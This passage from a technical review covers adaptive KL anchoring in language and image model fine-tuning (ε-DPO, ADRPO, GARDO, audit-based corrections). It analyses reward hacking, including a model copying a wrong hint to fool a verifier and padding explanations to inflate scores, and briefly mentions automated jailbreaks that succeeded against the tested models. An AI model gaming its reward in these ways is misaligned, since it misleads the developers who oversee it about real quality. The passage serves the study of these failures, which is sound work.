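| TR-DPO, soft | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 40.5% | 33.8% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

ε-DPO leads on two of the three measures. On Mistral-7B Instruct it had the best length-adjusted score, 35.6%, but trailed SimPO on raw win rate (29.6% to 34.8%) and on Arena-Hard (17.2% to 21.0%).

A higher score could simply reflect more movement away from the reference model, so Lee and colleagues also compared how win rate varied with KL. They trained Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic-HH with four starting values of β and judged the responses with a preference model. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO. Both versions of TR-DPO reached higher KL, and their win rates were lower than ε-DPO's at the same KL.

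On Gorbatovski and colleagues' own frontier, TR-DPO does better than DPO, especially at high KL. The two papers used different models and judges. Lee and colleagues also reset the reference every 128 steps, a setting that tied with DPO on Anthropic-HH and lost to it on the summaries in the earlier Pythia tests. But Lee and colleagues' soft version used α = 0.6, which had done well in those tests, so the choice of interval doesn't explain the whole result.

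The frontier is good evidence for ε-DPO as a whole, but weaker evidence for setting β separately for each example. Because β differs so little within a batch, the useful part may be the changing baseline. Lee and colleagues don't report a run that would test this by giving every pair the same β, following ε-DPO's recorded baseline.

### What an average KL leaves unseen

An average can improve while a minority of prompts pass their peak, as the uneven-budget example showed. Lee and colleagues don't report KL or response quality separately for pairs with raised β and pairs with lowered β, and self-reinforcing movement would show up in that comparison.

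The direction of the KL also matters. Their training curves show the KL averaged over the reference's responses, whereas the penalty in the RLHF objective averages over the policy's. Suppose a policy gives 10% probability to a new response that the reference would produce with probability e^(−50), and otherwise matches the reference. The KL is only 0.11 nats when averaged over the reference's responses, but about 4.7 nats when averaged over the policy's.

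Gorbatovski and colleagues found differences between models trained with TR-DPO and DPO even when both had the same KL from the starting model. They matched the KL by setting β to 0.03 for TR-DPO and 0.01 for DPO. The TR-DPO model kept more probability on both the chosen and the rejected responses, which suggests that less had shifted to other text, and GPT-4 rated its answers higher. *C2-DPO* gives a theoretical reason to watch for this shift by showing that the DPO loss also follows from an optimization problem whose KL constraint covers only responses in the dataset.

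### Adding a target for total KL

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, combines fast local changes with slow tracking of total KL. The method, DualLoop-DPO, uses

β = βbase · (1 + 4H),

where H measures the model's uncertainty on the current batch. A slower loop multiplies βbase at each step by exp(0.01 · (KL − target)/target), using a smoothed KL and a target of 0.04. If KL stayed at twice the target, βbase would grow by about 1% per step. ε-DPO's baseline can change at a similar speed, but without a target to steer it.

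Chai's explanation that a high β amplifies updates and causes drift conflicts with the design of the slow loop, which raises β when drift is too high. Raising β reduces drift only if the tighter stopping point outweighs the stronger gradient, which is doubtful early in training. Chai reports win rates but not whether KL stayed near its target.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 300 pairs for 120 steps, with one random seed. DualLoop-DPO beat ε-DPO in 91.0% of comparisons with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but in 63.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its win rates against β-DPO were almost identical. ε-DPO's baseline has little time to move in such a short run. With the 40/10 shares, β would still be at 70% of its starting value.

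### Safety results

Lee and colleagues note that ε-DPO is a general-purpose method and may need additional safety measures. Both Chai and Gorbatovski's group tested safety more directly, with mixed results. GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's answers to 150 provocative prompts as more harmless than DPO's, though the models' training data included harmlessness comparisons. Gorbatovski's group also ran two automated jailbreak attacks, which rewrite harmful requests until a model complies. One succeeded every time against every model, and the other's best single template succeeded 94% to 99% of the time, so these tests could hardly have detected a difference between the models.

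Chai trained on UltraFeedback, which mainly concerns helpfulness, and compared responses to 200 safety prompts. Judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to a fixed β in 83.3% of comparisons, but preferred it to the untrained base model in only 30.5%. Every DPO variant in that test did worse than the base model. Chai suggests that closing the gap will probably require richer safety signals or training on several objectives at once.

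## ADRPO: loosening the anchor on high-scoring samples

β-DPO and ε-DPO adjust the anchor according to how far the policy has moved on a pair. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, adjust it according to how well a response scored. Their method, ADRPO, is for online reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own new responses. It loosens the anchor on samples that score above average, which they see as promising directions, and tightens it on samples that score below average, to keep the model near its reliable starting point.

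### When the penalty changes sign

ADRPO replaces the fixed β with β0 − A, where A is the sample's advantage:

loss = policy loss + (β0 − A) · D(π, πref)

For language models, D is the KL divergence. When A exceeds β0, the coefficient is negative, so moving away from the reference lowers the loss.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the anchor weakens as A approaches β0. Suppose a move of size s away from the reference gains A·s in reward and incurs a penalty of (c/2)·s², where c is the coefficient. The best move is then A/c, which is A/β0 with a fixed coefficient and A/(β0 − A) with ADRPO's coefficient of β0 − A. When A is half of β0, ADRPO's move is twice as large as the fixed-coefficient move, and at 90% it is ten times as large. At A = β0 the penalty is zero, so there is no best move. PPO-style clipping still limits each update, but not the total distance from the reference.

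Fan and colleagues clip A before using it, which rules out a negative coefficient in all their main runs.

| Experiment | β0 | Clipped range of A | Range of the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Language models | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.04 | 0 to 0.08 |
| Audio model, main run | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.04 | 0 to 0.08 |
| Audio model, narrow clip | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
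| Audio model, wide clip | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.08 | −0.04 to 0.12 |

Only the wide-clip audio run can reward distance from the reference model, but it probably does so often. The language and audio runs use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their mean reward and normally divides by their standard deviation. A typical advantage therefore has a magnitude of around 1, which is 25 times β0. If advantages are normally distributed, about 48% of samples in the wide-clip run have a negative KL coefficient.

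The same arithmetic applies to the main runs. About 97% of advantages fall outside ±0.04, so nearly all samples above the average have no anchor, and nearly all those below it have twice the usual one. With a reward that only marks answers right or wrong, a prompt that the model solves with probability p gets an average coefficient of about 2β0(1 − p). That is 0.06 on a prompt it solves a quarter of the time and 0.02 on one it solves three-quarters of the time, so the average anchor weakens as the model improves.

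For the image model, the effect depends on the scale of the reward, a CLIP score that measures how well an image matches its prompt. Reported scores are around 30. If training uses that scale, an image one point above average loses its anchor completely. If training instead uses the underlying cosine similarity, which is a hundred times smaller, the anchor's coefficient stays close to 1.

### How much of a high score is error

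Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error. Across responses to one prompt, let both follow normal curves, with variances σr² and σe². If A is in the reward's own units, then for a sample with advantage A

expected error = A · σe²/(σr² + σe²)

expected gain in true reward = A · σr²/(σr² + σe²)

ADRPO's coefficient falls by one for every unit of A, so the anchor weakens in step with the expected overscoring.

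But expected true reward also rises with A, which is the argument for the rule. If the error's standard deviation is half that of the true reward, a sample with A = 2 has an expected true gain of 1.6 and an expected error of 0.4, so loosening the anchor mostly helps the model learn real improvements. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of the true reward, the expected true gain is 0.4 and the expected error is 1.6. ADRPO loosens the anchor equally in both cases, because A alone isn't enough to determine how much of the score is error.

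Policy optimization already pushes harder toward samples with a larger A. ADRPO also uses A to weaken the KL anchor, so an overscored response gets both a stronger push and a weaker anchor. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse on some prompts. If eight responses are equally good and their scores differ only because of noise in the reward model, GRPO still stretches their advantages to the usual spread, and the responses that scored highest by chance lose their anchor.

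The error's share of a high score is the same at every score if errors are normal, but approaches 100% at the top if they are heavy-tailed. Rare exploits have a similar effect. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and one response in a hundred contains an exploit that adds 5 points to its score. Among samples scoring 2 points above the mean true reward, fewer than one in a thousand contains an exploit. Above about 3.4 points, most samples do, and at 5 points nearly all do. Clipping A keeps the coefficient from going below zero but still leaves these samples without an anchor.

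### The image experiment

The image model is Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), with 2 billion parameters. It is a flow-matching model, which learns a velocity v that carries random noise toward an image. The anchor is the squared distance between this velocity and the reference's, which stands in for the Wasserstein-2 distance, a measure of how far one distribution must move to become another. With u for the velocity that leads to a sampled image, the loss on that sample is

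A · |v − u|² + (β0 − A) · |v − vref|²

Here the sign change matters much less than in a language model. The coefficients of the two squared terms always add up to β0, so the loss has a minimum for every A, at

v = vref + (A/β0) · (u − vref)

If the same formula used a fixed coefficient, the loss would have no minimum when A was −β0 or lower, and training could push the model away from a poor image without limit. ADRPO prevents this by anchoring the model more strongly on poor samples, so some of its stability may come from tightening the anchor rather than loosening it.

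Fan and colleagues compared ADRPO with DPO, with ORW-CFM-W2 (an earlier online method with a fixed anchor), and with two larger models.

| Model | CLIP score | Diversity | Aesthetic score | BLIP score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 before training (2B) | 29.27 | 5.08 | 5.53 | 0.501 | 0.97 | 20.81 |
| SD3 with DPO | 31.30 | 4.78 | 5.82 | 0.509 | 1.48 | 21.31 |
| SD3 with ORW-CFM-W2 | 31.42 | 3.86 | 5.29 | 0.542 | 1.22 | 20.97 |
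| SD3 with ADRPO | 32.97 | 5.13 | 6.27 | 0.567 | 1.61 | 22.78 |
| SANA-1.5 (4.8B) | 32.18 | 4.31 | 5.89 | 0.526 | 1.45 | 21.85 |
| FLUX.1-Dev (12B) | 31.72 | 4.29 | 5.95 | 0.492 | 1.11 | 21.83 |

Training optimized only the CLIP score, so a rise in that column while others fell would be a sign of reward hacking. The fixed-anchor method showed this mildly, with its CLIP score rising by about two points while its aesthetic score and diversity fell. With ADRPO every column rose, although the gain in diversity over the starting model was far smaller than the standard error of about 0.5. On these measures, the results support the claim that ADRPO mitigates reward hacking.

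Diversity is the average CLIP distance between images, and PickScore is a CLIP model fine-tuned on human choices, so both could miss an exploit that works on CLIP. The BLIP score and ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, are better checks, and ADRPO leads on both. But all of these scores are automatic, and a model can score well on several of them in ways that people would not like.

The comparison also can't show that the adaptive coefficient caused the improvement. ADRPO's advantage term can push the model away from bad images, while ORW-CFM-W2 can't because it gives every sample a non-negative weight. A run with that advantage term and a fixed coefficient would have separated the effects of the two changes. The lead over the larger models is even weaker evidence about anchoring, since the training and test prompts both came largely from the DrawBench benchmark and only SD3 was fine-tuned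 on them.

Fan and colleagues also report that ADRPO reached the highest reward while staying close to the reference in Wasserstein-2 distance, so loosening the anchor on good samples evidently didn't cause large drift overall. They did not measure the distance separately for the samples with the weakest anchors.

### Language models and the claimed escape

For text, Fan and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. They used about 1,800 prompts, held out another 200 for testing, and took rewards from a 2-billion-parameter reward model. The baseline was GRPO with β fixed at 0.04. Fan and colleagues report that on Qwen3, ADRPO's outputs became less varied, then more varied, before its reward settled at five times GRPO's. They call this an "emergent ability" to escape local optima by exploring more.

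The same reward model supplied the training signal and the final measure, so the experiment can't show whether the answers improved or the policy got better at exploiting the reward model. The factor of five is also arbitrary, because training a reward model on comparisons determines only the differences between scores. Adding 1 to scores of 0.5 and 0.1, for example, preserves their difference but reduces their ratio from 5 to about 1.4.

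The increase in variety could simply come from the doubled anchor on below-average samples, which pulls the policy back toward a reference whose text may well be more varied. To show that the policy escaped a local optimum, one would need evidence that it was stuck in one, such as no further progress after restoring a fixed coefficient at that point.

Fan and colleagues also note that GRPO's reward stalled or fell late in training, and they credit ADRPO with preventing model collapse. But a falling proxy reward is a sign of unstable training rather than overoptimization, so this result doesn't show that ADRPO prevents overoptimization.

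The baseline may also have been too tightly anchored. In a separate test of GRPO on mathematics, *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a β of 0.04 delayed collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. ADRPO removes the anchor from about half the samples, and lowering β for every sample might have produced much of the same gain.

### Audio reasoning

The audio experiment has the most independent measure of success. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on multiple-choice questions about sounds, rewarding correct answers and the right format. They then tested it on a different benchmark, MMAU, using 1,000 questions with known answers.

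| Accuracy (%) | Sound | Music | Speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.37 | 64.37 | 69.07 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 77.18 | 70.66 | 74.77 | 74.2 |
| ADRPO, narrow clip | 82.58 | 71.26 | 74.47 | 76.1 |
| ADRPO, main run | 81.98 | 70.06 | 75.98 | 76.0 |
| ADRPO, wide clip | 84.08 | 69.46 | 73.57 | 75.7 |

ADRPO's main run answered 18 more questions correctly than GRPO. Judging by the percentages, it gained 16 on sound and 4 on speech and lost 2 on music. Each total has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so the 1.8-point lead is suggestive but not firm. Both ADRPO and ordinary GRPO beat Gemini 2.5 Pro (71.6%) and GPT-4o Audio (62.5%).

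The wide-clip run is the only test of a negative coefficient, and it didn't collapse. It did better than the main run on sound and worse on speech, which Fan and colleagues attribute to "excessive negative regularization". The difference on speech is eight questions out of 333, well within chance. Accuracy didn't depend much on how far the rule loosened the anchor, since the narrow clip, which never takes the coefficient below half of β0, did as well as the others.

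These results fit the view that an anchor mostly slows learning when an answer key supplies the reward. They are weak evidence about reward hacking, because a model has few ways to exploit a multiple-choice answer key.

### Loosening by difficulty

Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO*, set the anchor by how well the model is doing on the current batch. Their coefficient is

β · (1 + tanh(accuracy))/2

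with β = 0.02. It runs from half of β when every answer is wrong to 88% of β when every answer is right. The reasoning is that the reference is a poor guide on problems the model can't yet solve. ADRPO with a right-or-wrong reward does the reverse on average, giving hard prompts the tighter anchor because most of their samples fail.

A rule that loosens the anchor on hard problems loosens it where accepted answers are most likely to be wrong. Suppose a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers. About 1% of the accepted answers are then wrong if the model solves half of the problems, but about half are wrong if it solves only 1%. GRPO also gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when few are accepted, about 2.6 if one in eight is accepted compared with 1 if half are. Mathematics with a strict checker mostly avoids this danger, and Lin and colleagues tested their method only in that setting.

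In an ablation on Qwen3-8B, a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct. The adaptive anchor alone raised the average over six benchmarks from 74.0% to 75.2%. The whole gain came from AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, where the model solved three more. Scores fell slightly on three of the other benchmarks and did not change on the remaining two. Changing how often each problem appears in training instead raised the average to 76.3%, and combining both changes raised it to 76.7%.

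The adaptive coefficient is also always below the baseline's fixed 0.02, and it changes slowly. If batch accuracy rose from 30% to 60% during training, the coefficient would go from 0.013 to 0.015. Lin and colleagues don't test a fixed 0.014, so the small gain could come from a weaker anchor overall.

### Advantage-based limits on each update

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, included a control of this kind, though their method changes the limit on each update and not the reference penalty. They set the clipping range to

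0.2 + 0.1 · tanh(A) + 0.4 · p(1 − p)

where p is the share of correct answers to the prompt. Good samples can move further in one update, and so can all samples on prompts of middling difficulty. For comparison, they also trained with a uniformly wider range of 0.28. At p = 0.5, their rule allows 0.38 for correct answers and 0.22 for wrong ones, an average of 0.30, so the control is reasonably well matched.

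On Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 47.1% with the standard range, 48.7% with the wider one and 51.5% with the adaptive one. On a Qwen2.5 model specialized in mathematics, the figures were 33.8%, 41.2% and 42.4%. Widening the range for every sample accounted for about a third of the adaptive range's gain on Qwen3-8B and most of it on the Qwen2.5 model. The rest of the gain is evidence that advantage can be a useful signal when a program checks the answers.

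*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the opposite rule to penalties on each update, multiplying the penalty by the size of the advantage. In the simple calculation above, this means c = |A|/δ for some constant δ. The best move is then δ in one direction or the other, so a very high score can't move the policy further than a moderately high one. Yao and colleagues chose this rule so that the limit would not depend on the scale of the reward, and they report more stable and efficient training. Their penalty pulls toward the policy that generated the samples, not toward the reference.

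### Anchoring the correct answers instead

Methods that apply the reference anchor selectively also differ in which responses they anchor. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) is close to ADRPO in that it penalizes only wrong answers in which the model has become overconfident. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the reverse with CoKL, which penalizes only changes in the proportions among correct answers. CoKL separates this part of the KL divergence from two others: the change in the total probability of correct answers and the change in proportions among incorrect ones.

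The paper proves that the ideal policy under CoKL's penalty gives all its probability to accepted answers, in the same proportions as the reference. Suppose the reference solves a problem properly 39% of the time, fools the checker 1% of the time and fails otherwise. CoKL's ideal policy would solve it properly 97.5% of the time and fool the checker 2.5% of the time. CoKL's protection against the exploit therefore depends on the reference rarely using it. ADRPO removes the anchor from both kinds of accepted answer, so its penalty doesn't stop the exploit from displacing the proper solution. The paper reports that CoKL balances learning new tasks and keeping old abilities better than existing penalties do.

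Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, apply a constraint only when a response is flawed. The reference model repeats each of the policy's responses if it is fine and otherwise makes minimal corrections, and the policy then learns from the corrected version. On dialogue and coding tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, an ordinary KL penalty made the reward level off early, and training without any constraint eventually collapsed, but training with these corrections kept improving. However, Ma and colleagues discard any correction that doesn't score higher than the original. If a response has exploited the reward model, a correction that removes the exploit will usually score lower, so the policy will never learn from it.

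## GARDO: keeping the anchor where reward models disagree

A high score can come from a good response or from an error in the reward model, and ADRPO loosens the anchor in both cases. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses other reward models to tell the two apart. It trains image models on a single proxy reward and applies the KL penalty only to the roughly one-tenth of samples whose proxy scores look most inflated compared with the other models' scores.

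He et al. argue that when the proxy ranks two images correctly, an anchor just slows training, so only samples with misleading scores need a penalty.

### How the gate chooses samples

Reward models use different scales, so GARDO (Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization) converts each score to a win rate w, the share of the batch that an image outscores. Its uncertainty score is

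U(image) = w(proxy) − average w(auxiliary models).

The auxiliary models are ImageReward and a predictor of aesthetic ratings, and neither contributes to the reward. The table gives a worked example using an invented batch of five images for a shop sign prompt, with text accuracy as the proxy.

| Image | Text accuracy | Aesthetic | ImageReward | w, proxy | w, auxiliary average | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
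| A | 1.00 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.95 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.90 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.70 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| E | 0.40 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Image A has perfect lettering but the lowest score from both auxiliary models, so if GARDO keeps the anchor on one image in five, it keeps A's. Under ADRPO, A would instead lose its anchor first, because it has the highest advantage.

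The gate works by quota, so at 10% it selects the top two or three images in a group of 24, whether the group contains ten exploits or none. GARDO raises the quota by a tenth when the batch's average U is higher than in any of the last 20 batches, and cuts it by a tenth when the average is lower than in all of them. But if no scores are tied, every reward model has the same average win rate, so the average U is always zero. The average changes only when scores tie, and it falls as more images earn a perfect proxy score. As written, the adjustment therefore responds to ties in the proxy, not to how much the models disagree. In practice, the quota stayed near 10%.

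A flagged image also keeps its full reward. The policy still gets a push toward image A, with a KL penalty pulling the other way. The alternative is to lower the reward itself. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic reward for use with a KL penalty of strength β:

pessimistic reward = −β · log( average of e^(−r/β) over the plausible rewards r ).

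When β = 1 and four reward models all score a response at 1, the pessimistic reward is also 1. If three score it at 2 and one at −2, the mean is still 1, but the pessimistic reward is −0.67. As β shrinks, the anchor loosens and the pessimistic reward approaches the lowest of the four scores, so a looser anchor comes with a more pessimistic reward.

### Results

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on two tasks. In the text task, a program reads the words in the image and compares them with the prompt. In the GenEval task, an object detector checks counts, colors and positions. They then used reward models whose scores training had not optimized, including HPSv3, a recent model of human preferences, to score the trained models' images for 200 other prompts. "Unscaled" means that GRPO did not divide advantages by their standard deviation.

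| Method | Proxy | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (text / GenEval) | 0.58 / 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| **Text, 600 steps** | | | | | | |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| No penalty, unscaled | 0.92 | 4.88 | 0.68 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Uniform KL, unscaled | 0.86 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
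| GARDO without diversity term | 0.91 | 5.03 | 0.87 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 5.07 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| **GenEval, 2,000 steps** | | | | | | |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| No penalty, unscaled | 0.94 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Uniform KL, unscaled | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
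| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Training without a penalty leads to clear reward hacking, in which the proxy score rises and nearly all the other scores fall. A uniform KL penalty prevents this but slows learning. On the text task, GARDO gets almost all of the proxy gain and keeps the other scores at or near their starting values. On GenEval, it matches the unpenalized proxy score, but HPSv3 and PickScore both end below the starting model's. Longer training also causes some decline on the text task, where HPSv3 falls to 9.51 after 1,400 steps while text accuracy reaches 0.96.

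He and colleagues call the other metrics "unseen", but the gate uses two of them, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Although training doesn't reward high scores on these two, it penalizes images that score badly on them relative to the proxy. HPSv3 and PickScore are therefore better tests.

The full method also copies the policy into the reference at least every 100 steps, so even penalized samples are anchored only to a recent policy, not the original one. To encourage variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group. Average distances between images are only around 0.2, so this also weakens the push toward high-scoring images.

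The rows without the diversity term come closest to isolating the gate. Compared with the unscaled run without a penalty, the gate and the resets together prevent about 65% of the loss in HPSv3 on the text task and about 61% on GenEval, with almost no drop in proxy score. No run separates the gate from the resets. GARDO also uses β = 0.04 on about 10% of samples, an average of 0.004 per sample, while the uniform run uses 0.01 on all of them. A run that penalized a random 10% of samples, with the same resets, would show whether the gate's choice of samples matters.

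A second set of runs used a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, with β = 0.04 for both methods. After 400 steps on GenEval, GARDO had a proxy score of 0.95 and an HPSv3 of 12.17, compared with 0.72 and 11.51 for uniform KL. Without a penalty, HPSv3 fell to 5.66. GARDO's best result came from these runs, though its diversity dropped from 21.8 to 14.6. Diversity dropped slightly further with uniform KL.

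The anchor can also limit what a model learns. The GARDO paper tested this by training a model to draw one to nine objects and then asking it for ten. Accuracy was 1% before training. After training, it was 9% with a uniform KL penalty (β = 0.04), 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO.

The GARDO paper also tested adding the two auxiliary scores directly to the reward, with a weight of 0.1 each. Text accuracy then rose more slowly than under GARDO. The paper compared only the learning curves for text accuracy, so this doesn't show which approach produces better images.

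### Errors that reward models share

A second reward model helps because it provides evidence about the first one's error. Suppose the true reward and the two models' errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the first model gives a score of 2, its expected error is 1. If the second model also gives 2, the first model's expected error falls to 0.67. If the second model gives −1 instead, it rises to 1.67. But if the two models make identical errors, the second score adds no information and the expected error stays at 1.

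*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that disagreement between reward models can't reveal errors they share. If a response's true quality were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount, the scores and their disagreement would be unchanged, so nothing inside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases. Averaging the scores can't remove a shared error either. In one of the paper's tests, four reward models canceled each other's errors only about as well as 1.5 independent models would. The test measured errors against another learned model, whose own noise looks like shared error, so the true number of equivalent independent models may be somewhat higher.

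*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found the same limit in training. Ensembles were more robust than single reward models, especially when their members had different pretraining, but policies could still exploit errors that all the members shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that shared errors are likely when developers fine-tune every member from the same base model.

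GARDO's main tests are favorable in this respect because the proxies are a text reader and an object detector, whose scores depend little on how attractive an image is, which the auxiliary models measure. The proxy's errors would overlap more with those of the auxiliary models if the proxy were itself a model of human preferences.

### What the training record cannot reveal

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) ask how much any method can do without outside information about which answers are correct. They study reinforcement learning with a fixed verifier that accepts or rejects each response. They assume it accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks.

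The training record in their proofs contains every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. It lacks only separate evidence of correctness. The proofs also don't rely on any assumption about which accepted responses are likely to be right.

With the same verifier and the same random choices, a training run produces the same record whether every accepted response is correct or some are hacks. The policy samples the same first response, the verifier gives the same verdict, and the optimizer makes the same update, so every later step is also identical. A monitor that reads only the record must therefore raise the same alarms in both cases, which means its detection rate when hacks exist equals its false-alarm rate when they don't.

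Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help to identify them. Suppose programs A and B both pass a set of tests, but one solves the problem and the other has memorized the test answers. The test results would be the same if the programs' roles were reversed, so any judgment about A based on those results would be wrong in one of the two cases.

The same swap limits what a correction can achieve. Moya and colleagues define selective control as making hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely. This requires lowering the probability of B without lowering that of A in the first world, and the reverse in the second. A correction computed from the record makes the same update in both worlds, so it fails in at least one.

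They apply this result to KL penalties. If training follows the exact gradient from the reference, the KL cannot exceed (1 − p)/β, where p is the share of responses that the verifier accepts at the start. The probability of hacks can then change by at most √(KL/2). This bound is very weak at ordinary settings. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.04, the KL limit is 12.5 nats and the bound on the change in probability is 2.5, which is no constraint because a probability can't change by more than 1. To guarantee a change of at most 0.1, β would have to be 25, and training could then raise the odds of an accepted response by only about 4%.

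### Correcting with audited answers

An audit shows whether an accepted response is correct or a hack, which the record does not. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate the direction in parameter space that makes hacks more likely. They remove the part of that direction that lies along the reward gradient, so the correction doesn't slow the growth in acceptance, and then subtract the rest from the update. Accepted responses are either correct or hacks, so if acceptance keeps growing while hacks decline, correct responses must become more likely.

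Their guarantee holds only if audits cover every hack the policy might produce and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push toward hacks. Audits of a random sample can estimate the same direction, with more noise, if audited hacks that were less likely to be selected get more weight.

They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, which had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given rule. The verifier checked only the last pair, and every prompt included a hint that was wrong except for that pair, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on a mix of correct, hacked and rejected answers. The table gives averages over five runs after 20 rounds without a KL penalty.

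| Method | Correct | Hacks | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Audit correction, all accepted responses | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.9% |
| Audit correction, a quarter of them | 95.2% | 4.4% | 99.5% |
| Same, without removing the reward direction | 96.1% | 3.4% | 99.5% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took only 72 labels per run on average. Removing the reward direction made the model improve faster but didn't raise its final accuracy. The main benefit came from the labels. This was also an easy case, with one planted exploit, perfect audits and a model that could already solve the task.

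A KL anchor could also have helped here. Correct answers and hacks get the same reward, so the KL-regularized optimum preserves their starting ratio. About 44% of accepted answers were correct at the start. If that share was similar across prompts, training with even a very weak anchor would ideally end with about 44% correct answers, compared with 2.2% for GRPO, though still far fewer than in the audited runs.

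Developers can also audit a verifier before training starts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. They could compute the real reasons exactly, so they knew the true score of every explanation. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited reasons were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant extra reasons. Training against it led the model to pad its explanations. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

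Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had tested this verifier on explanations of known quality. It preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time and scored explanations too high on average. Across several flawed verifiers, these two measurements and a short pilot run predicted the kind of failure that would follow, but did not reliably predict its size. At the same rate of wrong rankings, verifiers that scored too high did more damage than those that scored too low. This supports GARDO's choice to penalize a sample only when the proxy ranks it higher than the other models do.

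### What this means for gates in practice

The theorem by Moya and colleagues applies to rules that set the anchor from the policy, the reference and the reward. In the digit task, for example, ADRPO would treat a correct answer and a copied hint alike. The theorem concerns verifiers that accept or reject, but its argument also works for preference labels if we assume nothing about how they relate to quality.

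Adding auxiliary models, as GARDO does, is not enough to avoid the theorem, because their scores would be the same in both worlds. The models help only if their scores are related to true quality, which is a reasonable assumption for models trained on human judgments. An audit that reveals the true label doesn't need this assumption.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show that such gates fail in practice. It allows for worlds in which natural answers are wrong and strange ones are right, but real errors tend to follow patterns. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor may succeed on a particular task, and that knowledge of the task can rule out the worlds their proofs rely on.

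Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found one such pattern. They trained a reward model, InfoRM, to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. In its internal representation, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the starting model's responses, while ordinary responses stayed close. The pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets but did not appear in a standard reward model.

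Their comparisons also show where a uniform KL penalty matters. They trained one policy on InfoRM's reward without a KL penalty and compared it with policies trained on a standard reward model, with and without the penalty. The table gives the InfoRM policy's wins and losses against each opponent as judged by GPT-4, excluding ties, and more losses mean a stronger opponent.

| Model | Helpfulness, opponent without KL | Helpfulness, opponent with KL | Harmlessness, opponent without KL | Harmlessness, opponent with KL |
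|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.5 / 13.9 | 64.4 / 9.9 | 63.6 / 7.6 | 34.9 / 28.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5 / 8.6 | 70.5 / 9.1 | 68.6 / 9.5 | 37.6 / 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1 / 13.4 | 62.1 / 14.7 | 69.7 / 5.9 | 29.7 / 37.8 |
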